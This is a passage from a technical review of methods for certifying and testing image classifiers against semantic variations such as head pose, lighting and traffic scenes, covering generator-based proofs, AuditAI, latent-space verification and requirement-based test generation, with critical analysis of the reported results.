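which contains every picture that the generator g draws from *x* with a code *u* of length at most ε. They choose ε so that the ball of codes is just large enough to contain the average code for every pair in a separate set of validation pictures. The specification then covers roughly the changes that somebody has photographed, and nobody has to find or name a direction.

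For lighting, Wong and Kolter used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The classifier labelled every pixel with a material, such as fabric or plastic. They certified it with randomized smoothing, adding random noise to the generator's latent code, so the certificates are statistical.

They trained the lighting classifier for smoothing, with enough noise in principle to certify the whole set of lighting changes. It labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly in relit pictures, and they could certify 12.4% of pixels against lighting changes up to the median size in the data. The task was hard even without certificates, since their most accurate model on relit pictures labelled only 45.2% of pixels correctly.

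In another experiment, the changes were twelve kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, including blur, fog and compression. With the strongest smoothing, 39.4% of pictures had a certificate for changes up to the median size, and none had one for changes up to the 75th percentile.

A tester could build the same kind of set for head angle by photographing many people at several angles. The generator would still have to generate the unseen side of a stranger's head from a frontal photograph, but the photographs of other people would show how far its output usually is from the truth. Wong and Kolter make this comparison for their own sets by holding back some real pairs. For each pair, they search the set S(*x*) for the generated picture closest to the real altered one. They also measure the average generated picture and the one furthest away. The table gives the mean squared difference per pixel.

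| Changes | Closest picture | Average picture | Furthest picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, size and position of digits | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Damage to CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

(One of their tables swaps the last two figures for lighting, which would make the average larger than the maximum.)

The error of the closest picture matters most for a certificate, because it measures how nearly the set contains the real photograph. Wong and Kolter call an error of 0.006 low, and it probably is for training a classifier, but it is large for a proof. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared difference of 0.006 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.08 per pixel, or two and a half times the common certificate radius of 8/255. The error rose to 0.009 for images four times as wide and four times as tall.

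The distance to the furthest picture is a less useful measure. It can be large because the generator draws false pictures, but a correct set of rotated digits also contains pictures that differ greatly from any given member. Wong and Kolter therefore do not try to reduce it.

### When the generator and the photographs disagree

All of these proofs are open to the same objection, which has four steps:

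1. The verifier proves that the classifier is right about every picture that the generator draws from a certain set of codes.
2. The specification concerns photographs, such as every photograph of this woman with her head turned by less than 30 degrees.
3. The proof therefore establishes the specification only if each of those photographs is so close to one of the generated pictures that the classifier must give both the same answer.
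4. Generators do not reliably come that close.

Few people would dispute that the verifier's proof is about generated images, or that the specification is about photographs. The argument depends on how closely the generated images must resemble photographs and how closely they do.

Judging by Wong and Kolter's figures, an ordinary pixel-ball certificate is far from covering the difference between generated pictures and real photographs. It would extend the guarantee to the photographs if, for example, each one differed from some generated picture by at most 0.03 in every pixel, and the classifier provably gave the same answer throughout the ball of radius 0.03 around each generated picture. But the typical difference is 0.08. A photograph with that difference has at least one pixel that is off by 0.08 or more, so it is outside the ball. Balls large enough to contain it would be much harder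 to certify, and some photographs will have larger errors, since 0.08 is an average over test pictures.

Faces raise two more doubts, besides poor likenesses and the shortage of turned heads in the training photographs. A thin metal glasses frame is narrower than one pixel in a 64 by 64 image. Yuan and colleagues also found, in experiments with simple drawn squares, that a generator could produce a change only up to the largest extent in its training pictures.

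The generator can also produce images that should not be in the set. If the glasses fade in its images as the head approaches 28 degrees, the proof fails for a classifier that correctly answers "no glasses" and succeeds for one that wrongly keeps answering "glasses". At the outer limit of Wong and Kolter's lighting set, generated shadows became dark enough to hide objects, so a failure there would be little evidence of a fault in the classifier.

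GCert's claim to be sound and complete concerns only the pictures its generator draws, not how the classifier treats photographs. Yuan and colleagues call a line of codes sound if it misses no mutated picture, and argue that continuity ensures this. They define a mutated picture as one that the generator draws from a code moved along the direction. A photograph of the woman at 20 degrees therefore doesn't count as a mutated picture unless the generator happens to draw it, and the line can be sound without including it. "Complete" means that the verifier can prove every true statement about the generator's pictures.

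Yuan and colleagues discuss one version of the problem, in which an attacker uses a kind of change that was absent from the generator's training data. They reply that no verification tool covers properties outside its specification, and that users can add the missing change by training the generator further. They found that a few dozen pictures were enough for this. This answer is reasonable for a missing kind of change, such as open eyes in a generator trained only on closed ones. It doesn't help with a head turn that the generator has learned but draws slightly wrong, because the user has no missing category to notice.

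Wong and Kolter reply that a set for testing resistance to attack should be too large rather than too small. They also prove that the distance to real altered pictures shrinks towards zero as their training objective approaches its theoretical best. They note that in practice such generators usually stop well short of that limit, so they measure the error on held-out pairs. An auditor can repeat that measurement for any generator, provided somebody has photographed the same people at known angles.

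Formula-based proofs have a smaller version of this gap. A real camera does not rotate a picture exactly as a formula does, but anyone can read the formula and check it. A generator's version of a 20-degree turn is spread over thousands of neurons, so an auditor can check it only by comparing the generator's pictures with photographs. Without that comparison, certifying the eyeglasses classifier along the pose direction proves only that it detects glasses in every picture this generator draws of this woman along that line. To claim the same of the woman herself, the auditor would also need empirical evidence, rather than a proof, that the generator depicts her accurately.

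## AuditAI and verification inside a shared latent space

ApproxLine and GCert propagate bounds through a generator, so their proofs apply to the images it generates. In AuditAI, the classifier takes the latent code directly as input, so the verifier only has to propagate bounds from the code through the last few layers to the label, without generating an image.

### One encoder for two networks

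Bharadhwaj and colleagues first consider verifying through a generator. Given a generator that could turn any face by a chosen number of degrees, an auditor could enclose all the turned pictures, propagate the enclosure through the classifier, and widen the range of angles until the proof failed. They object that it is unrealistic to assume such a generator already exists, and that a convex enclosure of the pictures would be much larger than necessary, so the auditor might verify a range of only one degree, which is too narrow to be useful.

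They therefore split the classifier f into two parts. An encoder e turns the photograph *x* into a latent code, and a small network f_d, the *downstream classifier*, turns the code into scores for the labels:

f(*x*) = f_d(e(*x*)).

A generator uses the same codes to redraw the photograph. To test head pose, the verifier takes the code of one photograph, lets the numbers that represent pose vary by up to ε, keeps the others fixed, and computes bounds on the scores. If "glasses" has the higher score even in the worst case, the prediction for that photograph is certified for all pose changes in that range.

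The verifier skips both the encoder and the generator, so the computation needed for a proof does not depend on the photograph's size or the number of layers in the encoder. People still need the generator to tell what the pose numbers mean, because they have to look at the images it produces to see that changing those numbers turns the head.

### The training objective

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train for three goals at once by minimising

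L = L_task + γ·L_spec + δ·L_gen,

where γ and δ set the weights of the second and third terms.

L_task trains the classifier to label the training photographs correctly. It is the usual *cross-entropy* loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a woman in glasses a score of 2.4 for "glasses" and 0.1 for "no glasses". These scores give "glasses" a probability of 91%, so the loss is 0.10.

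L_spec applies the same loss to the worst scores that the CROWN-IBP bounds allow. Suppose that over the whole pose range, the bounds put the "glasses" score between 1.2 and 3.0 and the "no glasses" score between −0.5 and 0.8. In the worst case, "glasses" scores 1.2 and "no glasses" scores 0.8. "Glasses" is still ahead, so the specification is proved, but its probability is only 60% and the loss is 0.51. Training therefore keeps pushing the two ranges apart, even for photographs that are already certified. This is certified training, with the range defined on latent codes instead of pixels.

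L_gen is the generator's loss. It keeps the codes meaningful, so that changing the pose numbers still turns the head in the generated image. Without it, training on the other two terms could produce codes that are easy to classify but that nobody can interpret.

The implementation notes describe a process closer to three stages, although the formula suggests training all the parts together. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used an existing generator or trained one, obtained an encoder for it, and then trained the downstream classifier for 100 passes through the data, with ordinary training for the first five and certified training for the rest. This took seven or eight hours on one graphics card. They do not report γ or δ, or say whether the encoder kept changing in the last stage.

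### The four sets of images

The downstream classifier had five fully connected layers with ReLUs in every experiment. The generators differed:

| Images | Generator | What the classifier decides | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 70,000 portraits | StyleGAN | Whether the person wears eyeglasses | Head pose, or expression |
| LSUN Tower, 50,000 photographs | StyleGAN | Whether there is green vegetation on the tower | Clouds, or brightness |
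| CheXpert, 200,000 chest X-rays | PGGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN | Whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, edema or a fracture (three classifiers) | Differences among X-rays with the same label |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | BigBiGAN | Which class the object belongs to | Differences among pictures of the same class |

BigBiGAN comes with an encoder. For the other generators, Bharadhwaj and colleagues obtained one by *GAN inversion*, which finds the code from which a trained generator best reproduces a given photograph.

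Only the tests on faces and towers vary a feature that a person can name. In the ImageNet tests, the code for a hen may move towards a hen that faces the other way, stands on different ground or belongs to another breed, and the range ε does not distinguish between these changes. The results show how much variation the classifier provably tolerates, but a user could not turn them into a rule about when to rely on it.

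FFHQ has no labels for eyeglasses, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues must have obtained them another way, which they do not describe. Errors in those labels could also affect the results.

### How often the proofs succeeded

The table gives the verified error on held-out images, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds. Each range has its own classifier, trained with that range's ε.

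| Unit test | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, pose varies | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Eyeglasses, expression varies | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Vegetation, clouds vary | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Vegetation, brightness varies | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Edema | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Fracture | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

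If the auditor requires a verified error of at most 5%, every test passes at ε = 0.5 and none passes at ε = 1.0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the pose result as a verified error of up to 20% for variations "over 50% larger" than nominal. But their nominal value is 2.0, so an ε of 1.0 is 50% of nominal rather than 50% larger than it.

The verified errors for ε = 2.0 are poor. A classifier that always gave the more common answer, whether "glasses" or "no glasses", would have a verified error of 0.5 or less, because a verifier could prove it right for every face with that label, which is at least half of the test set. The trained classifier's 0.58 for expression is worse than that, and its 0.48 for pose is hardly better.

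ImageNet was harder. Its codes are on a different scale, so the ranges look much smaller. At ε = 0.005, Bharadhwaj and colleagues measured an average verified error of 0.20 over the 100 classes, with 0.07 for the best class and 0.41 for the worst. The average rose to 0.51 at ε = 0.01 and 0.89 at ε = 0.02.

A missing certificate can mean that the classifier misclassifies the original photograph, that it classifies the photograph correctly but misclassifies another code in the range, or that it is correct throughout the range but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The main results do not separate these cases because they include no error rate for ε = 0. But in an extra experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained one eyeglasses classifier with ε = 1.0 and tested verification over every range. For pose, its verified error was 0.005 at ε = 0.5 and 0.51 at ε = 2.0.

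A photograph that the classifier gets wrong can't have a certificate at any range, so this classifier was wrong about at most 0.5% of the original faces. Nearly all of the 51% must come from mistakes at other codes or from loose bounds. The auditor could easily find out which by trying many pose codes for each face and looking for a wrong answer, since a five-layer network can score thousands of codes in well under a second. If pose is a single number, the exact line-cutting method that ApproxLine builds on could probably settle every case.

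The extra experiment also suggests that training for a wide range helps little. At ε = 2.0, the classifier trained for that range had a verified error of 0.48 for pose, and the one trained for half that range had 0.51, a difference about as large as the variation between individual training runs. None of the tables includes a classifier trained without L_spec, so we can't tell how much of AuditAI's performance comes from certified training and how much from classifying latent codes instead of pixels.

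### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The paper's only theorem, Theorem 1, concerns specifications that are linear in the scores, such as "the score for 'no glasses' minus the score for 'glasses' is at most zero". According to the theorem, the verifier is "guaranteed to be able to generate a proof for verifying whether" such a specification holds for every code in the range. In their blog post about the paper, Bharadhwaj and colleagues promise a proof of whether the verification is "true or false".

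The paper's argument supports a weaker claim than this, because the verifier relies on bounds. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge below their proof that a loose bound can make the verifier reject a true specification, which they call erring on the side of caution.

Theorem 1 therefore shows that the method is sound, but not that it is complete. An auditor can trust a certificate for what it covers. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the model makes mistakes, so the auditor needs to look for an actual mistake before sending the model back to its designer. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN with branch and bound would be a natural addition, since a five-layer downstream classifier is small by the standards of today's verification competitions.

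### The brightness check

Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise that a proof about latent codes might not hold for real changes to a picture, so they test this for brightness. They took 1,000 tower images that AuditAI had certified, varied the brightness directly in the pixels, and counted the images for which some change in brightness made the classifier give a wrong answer. There were 96 such images for the classifier trained with ε = 0.5 and 85 for the one trained with ε = 1.5. They conclude that the certificates also hold for real pixel changes.

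However, they used CROWN-IBP to decide whether an image could be attacked, and CROWN-IBP cannot show that an attack exists. When its bounds fail to prove the specification, the specification may still be true, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

If the 96 images are the ones for which CROWN-IBP found no proof, the number of real failures is between 0 and 96. This reading is better for AuditAI than a literal reading of "attacked", because the other 904 images would then have a proof in pixel space. A pixel-space proof must also cover the encoder, whose many layers loosen the bounds, so some of the 96 may lack a proof only for that reason. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not state how far they varied the brightness, and nearly any classifier can tolerate a small enough change.

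The drop from 96 to 85 means little, because a difference that small could easily be chance in samples of this size. The two groups of images also differ. AuditAI certified 99% of the test images at ε = 0.5 but only 65% at ε = 1.5, and the images certified at ε = 1.5 are likely to be the easier ones. Brightness has a single parameter, so an auditor could count real failures by running the classifier on each image at a few hundred brightness levels.

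### The comparison with pixel-based training

The main evidence that AuditAI certifies more variation than earlier methods comes from ImageNet. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used CROWN-IBP to train one model with AuditAI and another with certified training on pixel balls, choosing the ranges so that both models had the same verified error. To compare a range of pixels with a range of latent codes, they propagated the pixel ball to the latent layer and measured how much the code could change, as a percentage of its nominal value.

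| Verified error of both models | Latent variation, pixel-based training | Latent variation, AuditAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 0.88 | 0.21% | 20% |

AuditAI's range is 86 times as wide in the first row and 95 times as wide in the second. This is consistent with the earlier finding that pixel balls contain very little semantic variation.

But AuditAI's proof starts from the code and covers only five layers, whereas the pixel-based proof starts from the photograph and covers the entire network, including the layers that produce the code. Bounds widen most in those layers, so some of AuditAI's advantage must come from leaving them out, although the comparison does not show how much.

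A verified error of 0.88 also means that neither model had a certificate for more than 12% of the test images. In their introduction, Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead report a "verified accuracy of 88%" for the same comparison. The tables support reading 0.88 as the error, because AuditAI's verified error at ε = 0.02 was 0.89.

Their summaries also disagree on the size of the advantage. According to the blog post, AuditAI tolerates latent variations "around 20% larger" than the pixel-based method does. This seems to misread the 20% in the table, which is a percentage of the code's nominal value, not an increase over the pixel-based method. A range that gives a verified error of almost 0.9 is listed as 20% in the comparison and as 100% in the table of ImageNet results, so the two must use different nominal values.

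They also translated AuditAI's latent ranges back into pictures and measured the distances between those pictures. By this measure, AuditAI's variations were only 20% larger at a verified error of 0.88, and 17% larger at 0.50. The figures in the introduction are 25% for ImageNet, 22% for chest X-rays, 19% for towers and 24% for faces.

An advantage of 95 times in latent codes can shrink to 1.2 times in pixels because L2 distance adds up the squared changes in all the pixel values. Changing all 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour picture by 8/255, which a person would hardly notice, gives the same L2 distance as turning 148 of them from black to white. Faint noise can therefore have the same L2 distance as a visible change to a pair of glasses. An auditor would learn more from the latent comparison than from the pixel one, and more still from a comparison in degrees of head angle.

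### X-rays from a different source

A certificate is most useful if it helps on images unlike the training images. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on CheXpert with ε = 1.0 and running them on 5,000 X-rays from a different dataset, NIH Chest X-rays. In the table, precision is the share of positive answers that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier found.

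| Condition and training | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, pixel-based | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia, AuditAI | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Edema, pixel-based | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Edema, AuditAI | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

AuditAI did better on all six measures, by four or five percentage points. The accuracies have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05. If these come from four training runs, as in the other experiments, the accuracy gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error for pneumonia and about 1.8 times for edema. The six measures are also not independent, since precision, recall and accuracy come from the same answers. So this is only weak evidence that AuditAI has an advantage.

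Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the advantage to AuditAI's wider verified range, which is more likely to include a new X-ray. Comparing accuracy on X-rays inside and outside the range would have tested both this explanation and the spec sheet, but they report neither figure. They also don't compare AuditAI with an ordinary classifier. Certified training on pixels often lowers accuracy, so AuditAI may have done better partly because the other method did worse than an ordinary classifier would have.

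Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested the X-ray generator with a pneumonia classifier that other researchers had trained on real X-rays. For each range of codes, they generated 1,000 images and checked whether the classifier gave the intended label. It did so for 85% of the images at ε = 0.5, 84% at 1.0, 81% at 1.5 and 75% at 2.0. They take this as a sign of "highly reliable" images, but at the widest range the classifier disagreed with the intended label for one image in four. Some of these disagreements are probably the classifier's mistakes, and its accuracy on real X-rays from CheXpert would have shown how many to expect. The decline from 85% to 75% is more informative, because it suggests that some images lose their intended label as the range widens. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a range would be certified despite being wrong on those images.

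### The encoder is outside the proof

Suppose the encoder turns a woman's frontal portrait into the code (0, 3.1, −0.4), where the first number stands for pose. The verifier proves that the answer is "glasses" for every code (*p*, 3.1, −0.4) with *p* between −1 and 1. For a photograph of her with her head turned 20 degrees, the encoder returns (0.7, 3.0, −0.4). The pose number is in range, but the second number has changed from 3.1 to 3.0, so the proof does not cover this photograph.

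Real codes have hundreds of numbers, and when a head turns, the encoder will almost always change some besides the pose numbers. A certificate that varies only the pose numbers therefore strictly covers almost no real photograph except the one it started from. An auditor could measure how much the other numbers change across real photographs of turning heads, then let them vary a little too. This would make the certificate more relevant to real photographs but harder to prove.

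AuditAI has one advantage over proofs that run through a generator. Its classifier's answer depends on a photograph only through the photograph's code. If that code lies in the proved set, the classifier is guaranteed to give the proved answer, even if the generator would draw that face badly. With ApproxLine or GCert, a photograph is covered only if the generator can draw that exact picture. To check whether a photograph is covered, an AuditAI user can encode it and compare every number in the code with the proved set.

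The proof guarantees that the classifier will output "glasses" for every code in the woman's proved set, but not that this answer is correct. If a man without glasses has dark shadows around his eyes, the encoder may give him a code inside that set, and the classifier will then wrongly output "glasses". The encoder can also lose information. If it gives a face the same code with and without thin metal frames, any downstream classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two images. This is a practical concern with GAN inversion, because even good encoders do not reproduce every face faithfully.

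Researchers who verify other kinds of systems face the same problem and address it as part of the proof. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) presents a method for proving that a system that changes over time reaches a goal without entering unsafe regions. The method compresses the system's state into a shorter code and verifies the compressed version. The compressed version must be a *sound abstraction*, meaning that anything proved about it also holds for the original system. The method also includes guarantees on how accurately the learned model follows the codes over time.

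For the eyeglasses classifier, a sound abstraction would require a proof that the encoder puts every photograph of the woman, at every angle below 30 degrees, inside the verified set. Nobody can write that proof, because no formula describes how a photograph changes as the head turns. The auditor would have to photograph people at known angles and measure where the encoder places their codes.

### From latent units to degrees

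These results are in units of latent code, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues give no conversion to degrees. A pose range of ε = 1.0 could mean a turn of 5 degrees or 40. We therefore cannot tell from the verified error of 0.20 at that range whether the classifier meets the 30-degree specification for 80% of faces, nearly all of them or hardly any.

The choice of units can change the verified error. Suppose a turn of 30 degrees moves the pose number by 1, so that ε = 0.5 covers 15 degrees. If the encoder then multiplies every pose number by 10 and the first layer of the classifier divides it by 10, the classifier gives the same answers, but ε = 0.5 covers only 1.5 degrees and the verified error falls. If L_spec can change the encoder during training, stretching the codes in this way lowers the loss. A generator that requires codes of a fixed size would limit the stretching, which is another reason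 to keep L_gen in the objective. Even so, values of ε from different encoders cannot be compared.

The verified ranges are also centered on the angle in each photograph, not on the frontal view. If ε = 1.0 corresponded to 20 degrees, the range would be −20 to 20 degrees for a man photographed from the front, but 5 to 45 degrees for a woman photographed at 25 degrees. The same ε therefore covers different angles for different people, and for the woman it includes angles outside the specification.

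An auditor could work out the conversion from degrees to the pose number by photographing perhaps 100 people at known angles and encoding the pictures. The conversion would probably vary from person to person. If a 30-degree turn moved the pose number by 1.2 for some people and 2.0 for others, the auditor would need ε = 2.0 to cover that turn for everyone photographed from the front. At that range, AuditAI left 48% of the test faces without a certificate.

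### A listed range that no proof covers

AuditAI's spec sheet gives a range calculated from the verified ranges of the training faces. The lower end is the average of their lower ends minus one standard deviation, and the upper end is the average of their upper ends plus one standard deviation. This method can fail with as few as two faces.

Suppose the training set has one face turned to the left, with a pose code of −2, and one turned to the right, with a pose code of 2. With ε = 0.5, the proofs cover codes from −2.5 to −1.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5.

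- The lower ends are −2.5 and 1.5. Their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the listed range starts at −2.5.
- The upper ends are −1.5 and 2.5. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the listed range ends at 2.5.

The sheet lists a range of −2.5 to 2.5, but neither proof covers the values between −1.5 and 1.5, which make up 60% of that range. The uncovered values include 0, the code of a face looking straight at the camera.

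With thousands of faces at many angles, such a large gap is unlikely, because nearly every pose code will fall within some face's proof. But more data doesn't fix the formula's other fault, which is that it uses the codes of all the training faces, whether or not the verifier found a proof for them. A larger ε therefore always widens the listed range, even if most of the proofs then fail. For pose, raising ε from 0.5 to 2.0 would extend the range by 1.5 at each end, while the share of test faces without a certificate rose from 1% to 48%.

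The sheet lists the verified error next to each ε, so a careful user would see the problem. A safer sheet would leave out every stretch of pose codes where proofs often failed, so that the listed range would shrink when the classifier got worse.

### Later methods

An early version of AuditAI was a poster at a 2021 workshop on socially responsible machine learning. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments since. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2022) later argued for auditing robots that learn from data and interaction, because they may fail to comply with human preferences in increasingly subtle ways.

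AuditAI also requires the designer to build the classifier on top of a generator's encoder. Most designers will already have a classifier of their own. A method from Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, starts from such a classifier and attaches a latent space to it. (An LVM, or latent variable model, is a generative model that draws pictures from latent codes.)

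They cut the classifier in two. The early layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the later layers turn the features into a label. After the early layers, they add a small *encoding head*, which converts the features into a latent code, and they train a decoder to draw pictures from these codes. The encoding head has to be invertible, so that the verifier can also go backwards from codes to features. A proof then takes three steps:

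1. Choose a set of latent codes, such as those for one face at different angles.
2. Run the set backwards through the encoding head to find all the features that correspond to it.
3. Run those features forwards through the later layers and check that the label stays the same.

As in AuditAI, the verifier never uses the decoder. If verification finds a counterexample, the decoder turns it into an image so that a person can see which change caused the misclassification. A single-layer encoding head was usually enough for good images. The auditor can also choose where to split the classifier. With an earlier split, the proof covers more of the classifier, but this usually means longer codes and more layers to verify.

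Hanspal and Lomuscio describe three kinds of set. A *segment* connects the codes of two pictures, as in ApproxLine. Along an *axis*, only the numbers that represent one attribute change, such as the object's angle, as in AuditAI's pose test. Because Hanspal and Lomuscio train these numbers to follow a known attribute, they don't have to search a finished generator for a direction that turns the head. A *region* contains every code within ε of the original, which is close to AuditAI's tests on ImageNet.

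They also discuss the objection that the classifier helps to define the specification it has to meet, since its early layers are part of the encoder. They answer that one can treat the early layers and the encoding head together as an independent encoder, which makes the method no different from others that use an encoder to define the inputs. This is true mathematically, but a practical risk remains, as it does with AuditAI's shared encoder. If the early layers do not detect a thin pair of glasses, neither the classifier nor the specification will account for them.

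Hanspal and Lomuscio list two faults of encoders that their method does not solve. An encoding is *loose* if its set of codes includes pictures outside the specification, and *incomplete* if it leaves out pictures that belong there. AuditAI has both faults, as the man with shadows around his eyes and the woman turned by 20 degrees show. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore measure how well their sets of codes capture the intended variations, and they recommend latent-space proofs mainly for changes that are hard to define mathematically.

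## Test suites generated from written requirements

Proofs in latent space require a classifier that is built on an encoder or refitted with one, and so far they have worked only for small networks. Testing on a finite set of images has neither limit, because it only involves running the classifier and recording its outputs. Both the classifier and the generator can be large. Mozumder and colleagues build such tests from their if-then-shall requirements, using the precondition to determine which images to generate and the postcondition to determine which outputs pass.

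### From a requirement to a thousand pictures

The RBT4DNN method has three phases. The first labels every training picture with glossary terms. For driving scenes and faces, the labels come from scene graphs and from a model that answers questions about pictures. For handwritten digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height, and divides each scale into ranges with names such as "very thick".

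In the second phase, Mozumder and colleagues select the images whose labels satisfy the precondition, caption each one with the words of the precondition, and use them to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes all of the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They train a separate LoRA for each requirement. On one GPU, this took an average of 52 minutes per LoRA for digits and 83 minutes for driving scenes.

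In the third phase, they prompt the fine-tuned model with the precondition. Random starting noise gives a different picture each time. They run the network under test on every picture and check its output against the postcondition.

Prompting FLUX without fine-tuning produced pictures that differed from the training pictures in ways that matter to a driving network. Some cars drove in the opposite direction to the car with the camera, and the camera's vertical perspective shifted. Fine-tuning reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures by 75% for digits and driving scenes. For faces, the reduction was only 1.3%, or 26.4% when people had supplied the labels, probably because FLUX had already learned from many faces.

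Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements: six for digits, six for faces with eyeglasses, seven for driving and four for animals in ImageNet. They generated 1,000 pictures for each and repeated the experiment ten times.

The face requirements pair eyeglasses with features such as hair colour, and none concerns head angle. To test the 30-degree specification, a tester could add a glossary term such as "head turned by 20 to 30 degrees", label the training photographs with a head-pose estimator, and fine-tune on those that show both glasses and a turned head. Few photographs would match, but several of the existing requirements also had fewer than 300 matches. The resulting tests would show different people at that angle rather than one woman turning her head, so they would check for the correct label but not for invariance.

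### Do the pictures satisfy the precondition?

Mozumder and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier for each glossary term to check how often the generated pictures satisfied their preconditions. They ran these classifiers on 100 generated pictures per requirement, ten times. Across the 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the pictures satisfied their preconditions. The average for driving was 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%.

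The glossary classifiers also make mistakes, so the researchers ran them on real pictures whose labels satisfied the precondition. In driving scenes, 94.8% of these pictures matched, which suggests that the generator misses the precondition more often than the labels do. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers inspected eight pictures for the requirement with the 65% match rate, which was about driving in the leftmost lane outside an intersection. The classifiers had rejected four of the eight, but the researchers found only one unclear, because the road had no lane markings.

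For faces, 95.2% of generated pictures matched, compared with 85.2% of real ones. Mozumder and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the labels of the real photographs. Another possible reason is that the generator mostly produces typical cases, with large, obvious glasses and plainly wavy hair. If so, the generated pictures are also easier for the eyeglasses classifier than real photographs, and the tests will miss some of the classifier's faults.

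### What the tests found

At least one test failed for 17 of the 19 requirements. The digit classifier did worst on very thick sevens and passed 97% of the tests for the other digit requirements.

The eyeglasses classifier passed fewer than 90% of the tests for people with brown hair and for people in hats. With a generator fine-tuned on software labels, the classifier also fell below 90% for moustaches and bald heads. It had been right about only 90.3% of held-out photographs, so failing one test in ten is no surprise. Unlike the held-out score, the tests show which faces cause the trouble. The researchers thought gender might also matter, based on sample pictures from two other requirements, but five failures and five passes for each are too few to tell.

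The driving network passed every test for two of the seven requirements and 99.7% of the tests for two others. Its pass rates were much lower for the remaining three, which cover a vehicle close ahead, a red or yellow light, and a green light.

For ImageNet, three classifiers with accuracies of 85% to 87% passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. The pass rates are higher than the accuracies because a requirement such as "label as some kind of bird" accepts many labels. The insect requirement had the lowest pass rate. Of the pictures that caused failures on this requirement, 36.3% caused all three classifiers to fail, and their most common wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", both large flowers. One of these pictures shows a moth sitting on a daisy. A classifier that can give only one label has to leave out either the moth or the daisy, so this is hardly a fault in the network. However,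 one classifier often answered "tick", which is an arachnid rather than an insect. This looks like a real weakness, and the other two classifiers did not share it.

### The red light and the green light

When a test fails, the fault may lie with the network, the requirement or the generated picture. Mozumder and colleagues examined 30 random failures from each of the ten test suites with a pass rate below 90%. Several of them judged each picture independently. They found all 300 pictures realistic, and disagreed about only 1.7% of them when deciding whether the precondition held.

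Most of the failures under the red-light rule satisfied the precondition, so the network had broken the rule as written. But these failures involved distant lights, which led the researchers to suggest limiting the rule to lights within 25 metres. They did not test the revised rule. A tester could do so by fine-tuning the generator only on scenes with a nearby light. Failures on those scenes would be far more worrying than the original ones.

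The green-light rule requires the car to accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. All 30 sampled failures showed a vehicle within that distance, so the rule did not apply and the network was right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues think the image generator had not learned the distance precisely.

They estimate the rate of false alarms as

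(1 − *m*)(1 − *p*),

where *m* is the share of the examined failures that meet the precondition and *p* is the share of all tests that pass. For the green light, *m* was 0 and the false-alarm rate was 11.3%, so *p* must have been 88.7%. In other words, 11.3% of the tests failed, and on this estimate all of those failures were false.

The "false positive rates below 11.5%" in the summary of these results are percentages of all tests, including those that passed, so they do not show that nearly nine in ten failures were real. The share of failures that are false is 1 − *m*. The table compares the green-light suite with an invented one that has nearly the same false-alarm rate.

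| Test suite | Tests passed | Failures that meet the precondition | False alarms, share of all tests | False alarms, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Invented example | 45% | 80% | 11% | 20% |

A developer should take the failures in the invented suite very seriously, but could ignore nearly all of those in the green-light suite. Some of the green-light failures could still be real, because finding no real failures in a sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 9.5% of that suite's failures being real, or about 1% of its tests. The count of 17 requirements with failures nevertheless includes the green-light rule.

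The insect requirement has a milder version of the same problem. Its estimated false-alarm rate is 2.3%, and no ImageNet classifier failed more than 6.3% of the insect tests, so by the same formula at least a third of those failures were false alarms.

For the green light, the researchers fine-tuned the generator again, leaving out every training scene with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not meet the precondition either. They call this a refinement of the requirement, but its wording still covers a green light with a car 20 metres ahead. Because the new generator was fine-tuned without such scenes, its tests would probably miss a failure to accelerate in them.

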